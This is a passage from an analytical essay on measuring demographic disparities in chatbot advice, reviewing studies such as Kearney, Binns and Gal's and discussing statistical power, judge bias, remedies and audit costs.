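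The claim that the gap was an artifact is no better supported. Blinding the judge reduced the gap from 6 points to about 4, so about 2 points came from the judge's reaction to the label, provided that it didn't need the label to score any of the items correctly. The further drop from 4 to 3 with human labels could easily be chance, since their interval includes 4 and even 6. The result for names doesn't settle the matter either, because the chatbot may not have inferred anyone's race from a name and could still treat customers unequally when it has that information.

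The team could write: "When the memory stated the user's race, raters found 11% of replies to Black personas unsafe and 8% of replies to White ones. The true gap could be anywhere from about −1 to 7 points. With names or chat histories, any gap was smaller than 3 points." For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 11% and 8%, the team would need about 1,500 labeled transcripts per group, or 250 hours of work in total. Combining the human labels with the blinded judge's scores would reduce the amount of labeling needed.

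### Kearney, Binns and Gal's study

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether models give different advice to people from different groups who don't state their group in the question. They took 8,011 conversations from PRISM, which 1,396 people had held with 21 language models, and added a new question to the end of each. They used 102 medical questions, 100 legal questions, 100 about eligibility for US government benefits, 132 about politically charged facts, and 100 about what salary to request. Combining every conversation with every question gave about 4.3 million prompts for each of two models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The researchers recorded the probability of each answer to the yes-or-no questions and a single number for each salary question.

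In some of the five areas, answers to Black and White participants differed significantly on more than half of the questions, as did answers to women and men. Chance alone would produce significant differences on about 5% of questions. The average differences were much less striking. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White participants, but the largest average salary difference was just over $400. Both also tended to recommend medical care more often to non-White participants, except those of mixed ethnicity, and told women less often than men that they qualified for benefits.

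The study does well on several of the steps. Real people wrote the conversations, so no simulator could distort them, the short answers needed no judge, and a doctor vetted the medical questions. The statistical models also controlled for other attributes, such as age when comparing ethnic groups. The study also tested two AI models, which let it compare the direction of their differences across groups. The direction was similar for medical advice (a correlation of 0.68) and political facts (0.81), but tended to be opposite for legal advice (−0.52).

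The population is narrower than the word "Black" suggests to an American reader. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, and most of the participants from Africa were Black, so the study can't separate race from region. Its results are weak evidence of how the insurer's chatbot would treat Black Americans.

The choice of questions also affects the results. For medical and legal advice, Kearney and colleagues picked the question versions each model was most uncertain about. This makes small influences easier to detect, but the share of affected questions would probably be lower in ordinary use.

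The study doesn't describe the smallest gap that would matter or a correction for its many comparisons. About 100 answers follow each conversation, but the models used to estimate the average differences include no term for the conversation. If answers after the same conversation correlated at only 0.01, the variance of a group average would be about $1 + 99 \times 0.01 \approx 2$ times as large as for independent answers. The question-by-question counts aren't DIF tests, because they don't separate a gap specific to one question from the overall gap between groups. The study also didn't confirm its results on new items.

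The most important omission is a second identity cue. Kearney and colleagues attribute the differences to the models' hidden inferences about identity from how people write. But the conversations also differed in topic, and some participants may have stated their identity outright. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't analyze which features the models responded to.

Neplenbroek and colleagues later reran many of the questions on other models, using 50 questions from each area and correcting for multiple comparisons. Where groups differed significantly, the average gap between the two furthest apart was 0.8 percentage points on legal questions and 2.5 points on benefits questions. The researchers found that topic mattered more than group. Gemma's salary recommendations differed by $1,678 on average between two users from the same group who discussed different topics, and by $1,508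 between users from different groups who discussed the same topic.

Changing the cue could reverse a result. Kearney and colleagues found that older participants received lower salary recommendations and were less likely to be told to see a doctor. Weeber and colleagues found the opposite for both outcomes when the prompt stated the user's age. The two studies used different models, so the cue may not explain the whole reversal, but neither result alone establishes a general effect of age.

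This evidence supports the claim that several models gave slightly different average advice after real conversations with people from different groups. It doesn't support the explanation in the study's title, because the topics people discussed may explain the differences at least as well as how they talked.

### Can developers explain away real harm?

A critic could object that a developer who follows eight steps has eight chances to dismiss a real problem. The developer can blame the cue, then the simulator and then the judge, while customers keep getting bad advice. Suppose the developer accepts a real gap only if it is statistically significant in four independent tests, each with 80% power. The chance of passing all four is $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$, so the developer would dismiss a real gap more often than not.

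The steps should therefore refine the estimate of a gap rather than serve as tests it must pass to count as real. A team that writes down its analysis in advance can't keep adding checks until the gap disappears. The claim that a gap is an artifact also needs evidence. A developer who blames the judge should show how much the gap shrinks when the judge changes, with a margin of error. In the invented case, the judge would account for 2 of the 6 points, and the developer would still have to explain the other 4. The same checks can uncover a real disparity that a test missed.

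Deciding what to do requires less certainty than explaining the cause. If the insurer's chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month with customers identified as Black in its memory, a 3-point gap means 300 additional unsafe replies a month. The interval runs from 100 fewer to 700 more. If the chatbot doesn't need the race line, the insurer can delete it from the memory today and lose almost nothing, even if the gap later turns out to be chance.

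Some existing rules apply to a gap before anyone knows its cause. Alexander and colleagues mention the US four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates between groups, and New York City's requirement to report similar ratios for some hiring tools. They also cite a public audit of commercial face analysis systems, after which the companies it named improved their products. A simple ratio is a crude trigger, though, because the result can depend on which outcome is counted. In the invented case, Black personas get safe advice 89% of the time and White personas 92%, a ratio of 0.97, which is above four-fifths. The rates of unsafe advice are 11% and 8%, and the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.73, which is below four-fifths.

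Acting early works best when the remedy helps whatever the cause, such as giving every customer the same pharmacist-approved text on painkiller doses. Telling the chatbot to be more careful with Black customers could lead it to withhold even more information from them. Remedies also need testing, since Neplenbroek and colleagues found that telling models not to base advice on any user characteristics helped only with the political questions. The remaining steps are still worth completing after a quick fix, because if the judge caused the gap, changing the chatbot leaves the faulty judge in place for the next test.

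### Is the full procedure too expensive?

Model calls are the cheaper part of the test. Morla and colleagues say that their benchmark, which uses single decisions rather than long conversations, costs less than $10 per model to run. They also cite an auditing method that reached its target error with up to 40 times fewer queries than stratified sampling. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method of this kind, which chooses the next queries based on the answers so far. For judging, *LLM-FACETS* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of smaller models outperformed one large judge for as little as a seventh of the cost. A panel can still share a bias against one group, so these methods don't replace human labels within each group.

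A company could complete all eight steps before launch and run a shorter test with each update. The insurer's shorter test might use 50 high-risk items, two cues, identical follow-up messages and a blinded judge. The insurer would then repeat the full procedure only if the gap exceeded its limit.

This plan's weakness is that old results may not apply to a new version. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied personas as roles that models play, and tested whether the pattern of persona effects under one prompt could predict those under another. When the wording changed, relearning the pattern from new data worked better than rescaling the old one in all six pairs of model versions tested. Other changes, such as new examples in the prompt, often disrupted the pattern less. Young and Matthews recommend testing every configuration that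 a company deploys. Across their configurations, the share of responses that gave the same reference patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%.

A new chatbot version may also change the judge's error rates, so the insurer would need new human labels after a major update. A smaller company that can't afford them can still run the cheap version and publish a narrower claim, such as "With these two labels and this judge, we found a 4-point gap. We have not checked the judge against human raters."
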